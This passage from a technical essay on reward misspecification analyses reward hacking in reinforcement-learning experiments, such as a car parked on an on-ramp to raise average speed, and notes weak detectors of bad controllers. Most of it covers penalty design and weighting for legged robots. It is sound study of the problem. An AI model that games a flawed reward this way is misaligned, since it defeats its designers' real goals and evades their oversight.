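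| Type of fault | What is wrong | Example | Cases that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right quantities, wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | Another quantity stands in for the one wanted | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | Right kind of quantity, measured over too small an area | Speed monitored only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

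Pan and colleagues trained networks whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size and the behaviour changed qualitatively.

In the merging experiment, the score was the average speed of all cars, but the designer wanted short commutes. Small networks merged the self-driving car into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept it stopped on the on-ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second when nobody merges, and all 21 cars travel at 18 when the self-driving car merges. Merging gives an average of 18. Stopping on the ramp gives 20 × 20/21, or about 19, even though the car's passengers never get home. A controller that drives too clumsily to exploit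 this will merge, so its designer won't notice the flaw in the score.

In the pandemic case, the faulty reward omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many people in intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restriction low but was likely to be unpopular. In the diabetes case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. They counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward by cost, for a patient who struggles to pay. Many doctors would instead define it by medical risk, so the count of five harmful cases depends partly on whose wishes the true reward represents.

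The remaining four faults did no harm as the networks grew. In one, the score rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's own points. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints. Survival served both objectives, so optimising one improved the other. (Some controllers did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could neither crash nor shoot.)

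A flawed score can be harmless with larger networks and still cause harm with longer training. Another Riverraid score, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, did no damage as the network grew, but with more training steps the true reward rose at first and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the score tracks real quality early in training and later diverges from it.

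Sudden drops make it harder to watch for trouble and step in. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing would score 50 percent.

### How closely a score must match the objective

An optimiser can still exploit a score that correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also measured this correlation and found that it was strongly positive in most of the cases that went wrong. Only the merging experiment had a negative correlation.

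*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how this can happen. Designers choose a score with ordinary behaviour in mind, such as the way people usually drive, and within that behaviour higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. The correlation may not hold for other behaviour, such as stopping for good on an on-ramp, which people almost never do. The paper therefore measures the correlation, r, over the situations and actions of a base controller that represents ordinary behaviour. It defines reward hacking as a case where a controller optimised for the score earns less true reward than the base controller.

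This is a more usable test than an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, who called a score hackable if it ever ranks a worse controller above a better one. Practically every score does so somewhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a score is hackable in this sense doesn't show whether the controller it produces will do good or harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

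ΔT ≥ (1/r) × [ΔS − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

ΔS is the gain in score over the base controller and ΔT is the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base controller. χ² measures how unfamiliar the new controller's behaviour is. It is calculated by dividing how often each situation and action occurs under the new controller by how often it occurs under the base controller, averaging this ratio over the new controller's behaviour, and subtracting 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the score has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has improved by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have got worse. If the new controller does something that the base controller never does, the formula gives no guarantee.

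The formula suggests subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour from the score. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in several environments, including three of Pan's. In the diabetes simulation they swapped the roles, so that health was the true reward and the faulty score gave weight to the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Environment | Base controller | Trained on faulty score | With charge for unfamiliar behaviour | Trained on true reward |
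|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The second column of results confirms that optimising these scores without restraint does serious damage. Laidlaw and colleagues compared restraints rather than network sizes, so their results don't establish whether the damage arrives as suddenly as Pan and colleagues reported. The penalty helped a lot in the traffic and insulin environments but only a little in the pandemic one. The table also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because it uses the best penalty strength for each environment, chosen using the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure.

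The effect of a penalty depends on what it compares. Penalising differences in individual actions, as developers of language models commonly do, did not improve on the base controller in the insulin and pandemic simulations. If a controller gives slightly less insulin at each step, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, strengthen the guarantee. They calculate the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and train the controller against that worst case. In the example with χ² at 1.44, their guaranteed improvement is 0.40 instead of 0.35. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, their method also shows which weights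 would do the most damage, which can help a designer rank a list of omissions.

A small mistake in a score can make an optimiser choose the worst available behaviour if the bad state is easy to stay in. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for a world with three states, which can be illustrated with a parcel robot. The robot earns 20 points for each delivery. Before each one it must spend a step at a loading dock, where it loses 1 point per step for blocking other vehicles, and after each one it needs about 100 steps to return. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer forgets the blocked vehicles and gives the robot 1 point per step at the dock to help it learn the way there. Continuing to deliver now scores 21/102, or 0.21 per step, while staying at the dock forever scores 1 per step,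 so the optimiser stays at the dock. Any bonus above about 0.2 points per step would have the same effect.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers later derived how much a designer must specify to make a score safe under very strong optimisation, which is at least D/p bits (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. D compares the lowest acceptable result with the result of optimising an arbitrary score. If those results are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The designer then needs at least 2,300 bits, or about 50 words of ordinary text, if p is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion.

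The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, because a designer who rules out broken furniture rules out a vast number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number stays large, but I would not read it as a practical estimate for a robot in one building. However, they also prove that, under a mild condition, even a few bits of information about what the designer wants can produce a useful score if the optimiser is weak enough. The delivery robot with its 10 minutes is a simple example, since its owner gained from the faulty score until the optimiser went too far.

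### Does the harm save something the score rewards?

For each entry on the list, a designer can ask what the controller would save by causing the harm. The saving is usually time, distance, energy or the effort of precise control. The designer should then ask how much the harm would lower the score, for instance by ending the episode early. The table gives both answers for a robot scored on the number of parcels it delivers in a one-hour trial.

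| Omitted harm | What it saves | What it costs the score | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing close to people's feet | Distance | Nothing, unless it hits someone and has to stop | Exploited |
| Braking hard and wearing out the wheels | Time | Nothing within the hour | Exploited |
| Driving into a dead end | Nothing | Time | Avoided without a penalty |
| Tipping over | Time on corners | The rest of the trial | Avoided if the risk is large |
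| Leaving its lights on | Nothing | Nothing | Left to chance |

The row on tipping over needs arithmetic, because a harm that lowers the score may not lower it enough to change which behaviour the optimiser selects. Suppose a walking robot scores 100 points in a one-minute episode with a gentle gait and 105 with a rough one, but the rough gait has a 2 percent chance of breaking a leg, which loses half the episode's points on average. The rough gait then averages 0.98 × 105 + 0.02 × 52.5, or about 104 points, so the optimiser selects it. The chance of a break would have to exceed about 9.5 percent before the gentle gait scored higher. A break in the simulator loses only half a minute of walking, but a physical robot using the same gait would break a leg about once every 50 minutes.

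When it isn't obvious whether an optimiser will exploit an omission, the designer can write two crude controllers by hand, one that does the harm and one that avoids it, and compare their scores before training anything. If the harmful controller scores higher, the omission matters, and a penalty has to outweigh at least the gap between the two scores. A trained controller may gain more from the harm than a crude one does, and the comparison won't reveal a trick that nobody has thought of, such as parking on the on-ramp.

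## Writing penalty terms for known harms

When designers expect an optimiser to exploit something the score leaves out, they usually add a term for it. Each added term lowers the score of some behaviours, and the optimiser then moves to whichever behaviour now scores highest. Designers can often work out which behaviour that will be with a few lines of arithmetic before training starts.

### Three factors for a wheeled robot

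Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, describe the original experiment behind the maze robots in Floreano and Keller's review. They evolved neural networks directly on a Khepera, a round robot 55 millimetres across, in a looping corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. At each step the robot earned

V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn, as a share of the maximum. Δv is the difference between the wheels' signed speeds, scaled so that 0 means equal speeds and 1 means full speed in opposite directions. The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises to 1 as a wall gets close.

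The table gives the scores for five behaviours, with and without one of the factors. The scores are based on an assumed sensor reading of 0.3 in the open corridor, where the walls were close enough to keep some sensors slightly active most of the time.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Full score | Without V | Without 1 − √Δv | Without 1 − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
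| Spinning in place | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Driving into a wall, wheels turning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Creeping straight ahead | 0.025 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Cruising | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

When the score includes all three factors, the robot scores highest by cruising. Each factor rules out one useless strategy that the other two allow. Without the speed factor V, the robot scores higher by standing still than by cruising. Without the straightness factor it scores higher by spinning, and without the wall factor it scores higher by pushing against a wall with its wheels turning.

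Each controller drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for 5 seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had got stuck. With 80 controllers, a generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours. At first, most controllers spun the robot in place, and the best moved it straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second. The formula gives that movement a score of only about 0.018, but this was above zero, so selection could favour those controllers. By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove the robot in smooth laps without touching the walls.

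After that only their speed rose, and it levelled off at 48 millimetres per second out of a possible 80. No term in the score set this limit, which came from the slow sensors. A robot would have covered 24 millimetres between readings at full speed, against 14 at 48 millimetres per second, and the narrowest part of the corridor left 12.5 millimetres on either side. Going faster would have raised V but also caused more collisions, which the wall factor already penalised. A penalty can thus limit a quantity it doesn't include, provided that the trial reproduces the link between that quantity and the penalised one.

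The shape of a factor also matters. Because of the square root, a wheel difference of 0.04 lowers the robot's score by 20 percent. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys dozens of such scores, including one for the same task in which Lund and Miglino squared the difference instead. With squaring, a difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 0.16 percent. Squaring therefore mostly discourages sharp turns and spinning, whereas the square root also discourages slight curves.

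Floreano and Mondada later dropped the straightness factor. They gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down and a charger marked by a light. A robot that spent its charge going nowhere would stop and earn nothing more, so the design of the trial discouraged this behaviour without a separate term in the score. The charger stood next to a wall, so a robot that stayed on it lost points through the wall factor.

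### Multiplying and adding

Floreano and Mondada multiplied their terms. In the same survey, Nelson and colleagues list scores for the same task that add them. In 1997 Banzhaf and colleagues, for example, rewarded a Khepera by

v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r| − s

where v_l and v_r are the wheel speeds and s is the sum of the sensor readings. (They wrote it with the signs reversed and minimised it.) The first three terms come to twice the speed of the slower wheel. A spinning robot has one wheel going backwards, so it gets a negative score.

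Adding lets a robot make up for a harm with more of something else. Suppose that the three quantities in the table made up the sum V − √Δv − bi, where b is the weight of the wall term. Cruising would score 0.4 − 0.3b, and pushing against a wall 1 − b. If b is 0.5, the wall wins by 0.5 to 0.25, and b has to exceed about 0.86 before cruising does better. In the multiplied score a reading of 1 brings the step's earnings to zero whatever the speed. Logarithms show how the two forms are related:

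ln[V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)] = ln V + ln(1 − √Δv) + ln(1 − i)

Multiplying by 1 − i is like adding a penalty that is small when i is small and grows without limit as i approaches 1.

This protection applies to one step at a time, because the Khepera's score was an average over the trial. Four steps against a wall out of 80 lowered the robot's score by about 5 percent, however hard it hit. Gomi and Ide, who evolved gaits on a physical walking robot in 1998, instead multiplied totals for the whole trial. According to Nelson and colleagues, Gomi and Ide's score multiplied the number of leg strides by a factor that fell with each command exceeding the motors' current limit, a factor for balance, and a factor that fell whenever the belly scraped the floor. A robot that overloaded its motors throughout could not make up the lost score by taking more strides. Efficient gaits evolved within fifty generations.

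When terms are multiplied, one factor at zero hides progress on all the others. If every random controller in the first generation scores zero, selection has no basis for choosing among them, which Nelson and colleagues call the bootstrap problem. Evolution on the Khepera avoided this because a few early networks happened to creep forwards. With twenty factors, such luck would be much rarer. Adding the terms avoids the problem, since a robot that hits walls still scores more if it hits them less often. In 1998 Nordin and colleagues used a summed score for obstacle avoidance in 100 simulated runs, and 82 produced useful controllers. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which form is better in general. Multiplying is the safer choice for a harm that no amount of success should excuse, as long as the first controllers can score above zero.

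### A walking robot with weak servos

A designer who can't measure a harm directly has to penalise something related to it. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in QuadraTot, a four-legged robot with nine servo motors. Each servo switched itself off if its current, temperature or torque got too high. Violent gaits caused frequent, unpredictable shutdowns, so the same gait could score well on one trial and badly on the next.

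They moved evolution into a simulator, which allowed 40,000 trials per run where an earlier study on the physical robot had managed 180. They also penalised gaits with a high frequency f, which they defined as the number of times per second that the servos of a leg changed direction, averaged over the legs. Up to 1.67 there was no penalty. Above it, they multiplied the distance travelled by

e^(1.67 − f)

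At 3 hertz this factor is 0.26. Its effect on the score was larger because the score was 2 to the power of the distance squared. If distance is in metres, a 3-metre run scores 2⁹, or 512, at an acceptable frequency and about 1.5 at 3 hertz.

The penalty has to outweigh what a robot gains by stepping faster. Suppose distance rises in proportion to frequency. The discounted distance is then proportional to f × e^(1.67 − f), which falls as f rises above 1 hertz. It is 1.67 at the threshold and 0.79 at 3 hertz. Under this assumption, the best gait is at the threshold. In the experiment, gaits were above the threshold for a few early generations, then quickly settled below it.

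The penalty seems to have lowered the frequency, although Lee and colleagues had also slowed the rhythm fed into the network, from 4.2 to 0.64 hertz, and ran no comparison without the penalty. It did not protect the servos well enough. The best gaits from each of the 20 runs averaged 25.4 centimetres per second in simulation. On the physical robot, the fastest of them reached 14.5 centimetres per second, a record for that robot, but most of the others did badly. This was mainly because the servos were too weak and shut down, and because the simulation, which had no model of the servos, differed from the real machine.

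Frequency was only one cause of the shutdowns. A robot that moves slowly in a deep crouch rarely changes direction but still loads its knees heavily. The optimisation did not penalise such gaits, because the score left out torque and the simulated servos never failed. Floreano and Mondada's robot, by contrast, evolved on the hardware, so its slow sensors affected every trial.

### Energy and torque

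Reinforcement learning usually adds penalty terms to the score, since the score is already a sum of rewards. For a legged robot, the most common penalties use each joint's torque, τ, and angular speed, q̇, whose product is mechanical power.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested how far an energy penalty could go on its own. They trained a simulated Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, with the reward

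r = −20|v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20v*

Here v is the forward speed, v* the target speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω the rate of turning. The term τ·q̇ is the total power of the 12 motors, and the last term is a bonus for staying upright. A robot that stands still loses 20v* for missing the target speed and gains 20v* for staying upright, so its reward is zero. A robot moving at the target speed gets the full bonus minus the energy penalty.

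At a target speed of 0.375 metres per second, the robot learned to walk, moving one leg at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal legs in step, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. Nobody had specified these gaits, and the controllers also produced them on the physical robot. Without the energy term, every controller made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency. Fu and colleagues warn that such movements can burn out the motors.

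The energy penalty was a small part of the reward. If the energy figures are in joules per metre, the trot used about 40 watts and lost 1.6 points out of 18, while a hand-designed trotting controller at nearly the same speed used about 74 watts and would have lost 2.9. That 1.3-point difference was small compared with the reward for reaching the target speed, but a difference of that size determines which of two equally fast gaits scores higher. Tapping was possible because the other reward terms did not distinguish it from a trot.

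Torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the actions also fell during training, though the reward contained no penalties for them. Other designers penalise each of these separately. Fu and colleagues conclude that saving energy reduces all five as a by-product. This is good evidence that the penalties overlap, but it doesn't show that each quantity fell as far as it would have with its own penalty.

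A joint that pushes without moving exerts torque but produces no mechanical power, so the energy penalty is zero even as the motor heats up. Lupu and colleagues' cheaper robot, for example, could exceed its knee motors' rating just by standing on two bent legs. A torque penalty, −τ², discourages this stance and favours straighter legs, which carry the same weight with less torque at the knee.

A penalty on τ·q̇ can also understate energy use, because power is negative when a motor brakes a movement. If one joint works at 10 watts while another brakes at 10 watts, the sum is zero, but the robot has still used energy unless the braking motor returns it to the battery. Some designers therefore count only the positive part of each joint's power.

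### Smoothness

Penalties on jerky motion use the controller's output, written a_t for the action at step t. One version penalises the change since the last step, and the other penalises the change in that change:

action rate = (a_t − a_{t−1})²

action smoothness = (a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2})²

If a command rises steadily by 0.1 per step, its rate penalty is 0.01 and its smoothness penalty is zero. If it alternately rises and falls by 0.1 per step, the rate penalty is still 0.01 but the smoothness penalty is 0.04. The rate term penalizes all fast movement, including a useful swing of the leg, while the smoothness term mainly penalizes jitter, like the rapid foot movements that slid Lupu and colleagues' simulated robot across the floor.

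In practice the weights can weaken this distinction. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) gives the rate term a weight of 3 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. The steady movement then receives a penalty of 0.030 per step and the jitter 0.034. With these weights, the two terms together mostly slow down the robot's commands, so other terms have to discourage the shaking.

### Impacts

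The impulse when a foot hits the ground depends on the foot's speed and on how much of the robot's mass it has to stop. Bohlinger and Peters penalise the speed, which discourages stamping. They subtract the square of each foot's downward velocity from the score, so a foot that comes down half as fast incurs a quarter of the penalty.

Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, deal with the mass instead, and they use a bonus. Let Λ be the effective mass that the ground meets at the foot when the joints can give way, and Λ_L the effective mass if every joint were locked. In one direction, the impact mitigation factor is

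ξ = 1 − Λ/Λ_L

In three dimensions, the effective masses of the free and locked leg, Λ and Λ_L, are matrices, and ξ is the determinant of I − ΛΛ_L⁻¹. The reward is −log(1 − ξ). In one dimension, if the effective mass is 2 kilograms for the free leg and 8 for the locked one, ξ is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.4. If the leg can't give way in a given pose, ξ and the reward are both zero.

They added this bonus to a reward of 13 hand-written terms and trained a simulated robot called Husky. The table gives the robot's cost of transport without and with the bonus. Cost of transport is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed.

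| Ground | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.08 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
| Rough | 1.37 → 1.11 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.56 → 0.54 |

The costs of transport that Wang and colleagues list fell by about 3 to 20 percent, although they put the improvement at up to 32 percent. They also report that peak power on flat ground fell from 70 to 50 watts and that total joint torques fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

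Wang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they report energy results but no impact forces. The bonus depends on the leg's pose, not the foot's speed, so a controller could halve the effective mass, bring the foot down twice as fast and produce the same impulse. The lower torques make this less likely but don't rule it out. A designer who wants to protect a gearbox would do better to combine the bonus with a penalty on foot speed and to record the peak force.

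### A current reward table

Bohlinger and Peters train single controllers for up to 50 different legged robots. Their reward has two terms for following the commanded speed and turning rate, two small bonuses for staying alive, and 19 penalties. The table lists eleven of the penalties and the behaviour each one discourages. Terms for joints and feet are averages, so that a robot doesn't get a larger penalty just for having more legs.

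| Penalty | What it measures | Weight | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | τ² | 0.0004 | Straining, deep crouches |
| Power | Positive part of τq̇ | 0.0004 | Fast, forceful movements |
| Action rate | (a_t − a_{t−1})² | 3 | Abrupt commands |
| Action smoothness | (a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2})² | 0.1 | Jitter |
| Joint limits | Distance beyond the joint's range | 40 | Forcing a joint past its stop |
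| Self-collision | Number of collisions | 2 | Legs knocking together |
| Foot slip | Squared horizontal speed of feet on the ground | 0.1 | Skating |
| Foot descent | Squared downward speed of feet | 0.2 | Stamping |
| Air time | Shortfall from a minimum time in the air | 3 | Rapid tapping |
| Paired feet | Left and right foot both in the air | 1 | Hopping |
| Posture | Squared distance of joints from a normal pose | 20 | Odd stances |

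Only some of these terms protect the machine. The posture and paired-feet terms mainly keep the gait looking normal, and the posture term is one of the largest penalties. The robot loses 1.8 points if every joint is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) from its normal pose, but only 0.04 if every joint exerts 10 newton-metres. It is hard to tell from the weights alone what such a table protects, so it helps to put typical values into the formulas.

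The penalties can also outweigh the reward for the task. Perfect tracking earns 2 points for speed and 1 for turning. The speed term is 2 exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still earns 0.04 for speed and the full point for not turning, or 1.04 in all. Walking perfectly earns 3, so the extra penalties for walking can add up to 1.96 before standing still scores higher. That is about 0.1 each if 19 penalties share it equally. A designer who keeps adding reasonable penalties can end up with a robot that stands still.

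Bohlinger and Peters multiply the penalties by a number that rises from zero to one as the robot's performance improves, so it can learn to move before the penalties take full effect. Fu and colleagues' robot, which faced its energy penalty from the start, first learned to stand still and only later to walk. Bohlinger and Peters also replace any negative total with zero before adding the last of the survival bonuses. Without such a floor, a robot facing only negative scores could raise its total by falling over and ending the episode.

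With the floor in place, further harm doesn't lower the reward once the penalties have cancelled out the points for tracking. A robot with 3 points for tracking gets the same reward whether it has 4 points of penalties or 10, so at that moment it gains nothing by knocking its legs together less often. This is most likely to happen in the worst situations, such as a stumble, when the robot is also most likely to damage itself.

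### Why the list keeps growing

The 1994 Khepera score had three factors, while Bohlinger and Peters' reward has 23 terms, partly because the newer robots have more parts to control. A Khepera has two wheels, and the robots in the 2026 study have between 6 and 34 powered joints. A joint without its own term can end up against its mechanical stop, as the waist of Bora's humanoid did.

Adding one penalty can also make others necessary. A robot can reduce its energy use by barely lifting its feet, which then catch on the first obstacle. Designers have responded by adding rewards for foot clearance and time in the air. Fu and colleagues avoided the need for these rewards by training on slightly uneven ground, where a shuffling robot trips. When they trained on perfectly flat ground with the same energy penalty, all ten attempts produced tilted, unstable gaits. The uneven ground made up for the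 terms left out of their reward, much as the Khepera's simulated battery made up for a missing factor.

Designers cannot directly measure some harms in a simulator, such as wear in a gearbox. Torque, joint speed, acceleration and power each capture part of that wear, so designers penalise all four. Nelson and colleagues observed in 2008 that people write such scores by trial and error, and they still seem to. In *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*, Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) note that controllers which learn without example motions typically depend on hand-engineered rewards with many terms. For their robot, a jumping bicycle, they removed the hardware limits from the reward and instead ended the episode when the robot exceeded a limit.

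Training a robot to imitate example motions can shorten the list of penalty terms. Wang and colleagues also trained their robot to imitate 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement, using a second network that judged how dog-like each movement was, plus two terms for following commands. On flat ground at 1 metre per second, this controller had a cost of transport of 1.63, compared with 1.08 for the controller trained on the hand-written reward. The recording showed how a dog moves its limbs but contained nothing about the loads on this robot's motors. The comparison isn't strict, since either reward might have improved with more tuning, but imitation evidently doesn't remove the need for an energy term.

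Long lists of terms also persist because removing a term is riskier for the designer than keeping it. Wang and colleagues based their 13 terms on an earlier team's, and Bora's waist penalty came from another robot's settings. Some inherited terms probably do nothing. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2001 Khepera experiment by Ziegler and Banzhaf whose only term rewarded minimizing the difference between the wheel speeds. A robot standing still would have scored perfectly, but the controllers learned to drive around and avoid obstacles, and the survey doesn't explain why.

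Fu and colleagues' results are the best argument for a short list of penalty terms, but they cover one robot at three fixed speeds. When they trained one controller for the whole range of speeds with the same reward, it learned only two of the three gaits, and they had to start it off with examples from the separate controllers. The energy term was enough to produce a sensible gait, but they suggest adding a penalty on impacts for rough ground, which can otherwise damage the hardware quickly.

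A designer can find out which penalty terms matter by retraining with each one removed and comparing the harms, including those the score no longer counts. Fu and colleagues' training took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, so testing 19 penalties one at a time would take 19 days. This would still miss penalties that overlap, such as torque and power, where removing either changes little but removing both brings the harm back. With 171 possible pairs, the designer would have to choose the likely ones by looking at what the formulas have in common.

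## Setting the weight of a penalty

Every penalty term needs a weight, and the designer usually has to choose it before seeing any of the controllers it will select. The weight, written λ, sets how much of the score one unit of harm costs. An invented example with four gaits is enough to show how the choice of weight affects the result. A walking robot has the score

score = speed − λ × damage

and the optimiser can choose between gait A, which is fast and rough, gait B, which is slightly slower and much gentler, gait C, which is standing still, and gait D, a cautious walk.

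| Gait | Speed | Damage | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 | −1.40 | −3.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

A and B tie at λ = 1/3, where 1 − 0.8λ equals 0.8 − 0.2λ. Below that weight, A scores higher. B scores highest between 1/3 and 4. Above 4, B's score is negative, and the robot does best by standing still.

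The highest-scoring gait changes abruptly as the penalty weight λ increases. When λ passes 1/3, damage falls by three quarters and speed by only a fifth. The gait then stays the same until λ reaches 4, when the robot stops walking. A designer who finds the damage slightly too high at λ = 2 and triples the weight will get a robot that doesn't walk, not one with a slightly gentler gait. A real robot has many more gaits available, so the changes are often smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

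B's score also falls steadily, from 0.73 at λ = 1/3 to zero at λ = 4, while the gait stays the same. A graph of the best score against the weight would slope downwards even where the behaviour did not change, so anyone comparing weights should record speed and damage separately.

### The gait that never wins

D doesn't score highest at any weight. It scores higher than B only above λ = 6, where standing still (C) already scores higher than both. But D is still Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other gait improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. A and B are faster but do more damage, and C does less damage but doesn't move. The set of all Pareto-optimal options is called the Pareto front, or trade-off front.

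A graph with damage on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis shows why. Points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ. Raising the score moves the line up, and the highest-scoring gait is the last one it touches. When λ is small, the line is nearly flat and the last gait it touches is A, the fastest. As λ grows, the line gets steeper, and the last gait becomes B and eventually C. D lies below the straight line from C to B: at D's damage of 0.15, that line is at a speed of 0.6, but D's speed is only 0.5. A rising line therefore always passes D before it has passed both B and C.

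*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its own method, which uses weighted sums and so can't recover the parts of a front that curve inwards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal controller when controllers may act at random. A robot that used gait B three quarters of the time and stood still for the rest would average a speed of 0.6 and a damage of 0.15, which is better than D, so D is no longer Pareto-optimal once such mixtures are allowed. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this result, which is that the achievable averages form a convex shape, with no inward curves where a gait like D could lie. The weight still doesn't select the three-quarters mixture, because B, C and every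 mixture of the two score zero at λ = 4.

Whether a mixture is an acceptable substitute depends on the harm. Wear adds up over time, so average damage is the right measure. But if a motor burns out whenever damage exceeds 0.18, the mixture destroys it during the first spell of gait B, and D is the fastest gait the robot can survive. A designer could then penalise the square of the damage, so that D scores highest for weights between about 17 and 22. A limit on damage would select D more directly.

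If λ reflects a real cost, such as the cost of repairs per unit of damage, the jumps and the loss of D are not faults. Above λ = 4, no gait is worth the repairs it causes, so the robot should stand still. These effects become a problem when designers tune λ to get a particular behaviour.

### Weights on trained robots

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, found that the winning behaviour changed in a similar way when they varied the weight of an energy term for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. With a weight of 0 the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing almost together. With a weight of 1 it walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones. With a weight of 1.5 it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second.

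The energy term was a bonus for using little energy per metre, and another term rewarded matching the commanded speed. Both ranged from 0 to 1. A robot that ignores a fast command and stands still can therefore earn at most the energy weight from these two terms, while one that follows the command perfectly earns 1 plus some of the energy bonus. Leaving aside the smaller safety terms, standing still can't score higher than following the command if the energy weight is 1 or less, but it can at a larger weight if moving takes enough energy. A designer who knows the range of each term can do this calculation before training.

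Without known ranges, the weight depends on the units. If the robot in the example recorded damage as a percentage, the two thresholds would be 1/300 and 0.04 instead of 1/3 and 4. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of scale on a choice between three actions, each with two rewards. With equal weights, the optimiser settled on the compromise action. After the first reward was multiplied by 20, it chose the action that was best for that reward, both with equal weights and with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which were meant to favour the second reward.

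A weight that works in one setting may also fail in another. Liang and colleagues report that any one weight on Fu and colleagues' energy penalty, which grows with power, usually works only within a narrow range of speeds. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, raised the weight on staying upright from 2.0 to 3.5 when they moved their 25-centimetre robot from flat ground to slopes. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared ways of limiting harm on eight simulated tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. One method subtracted a penalty for harm from the reward. Its final controllers kept harm within the limit on 88 percent of tasks at the easiest level, 38 percent at the middle and 25 percent at the hardest.

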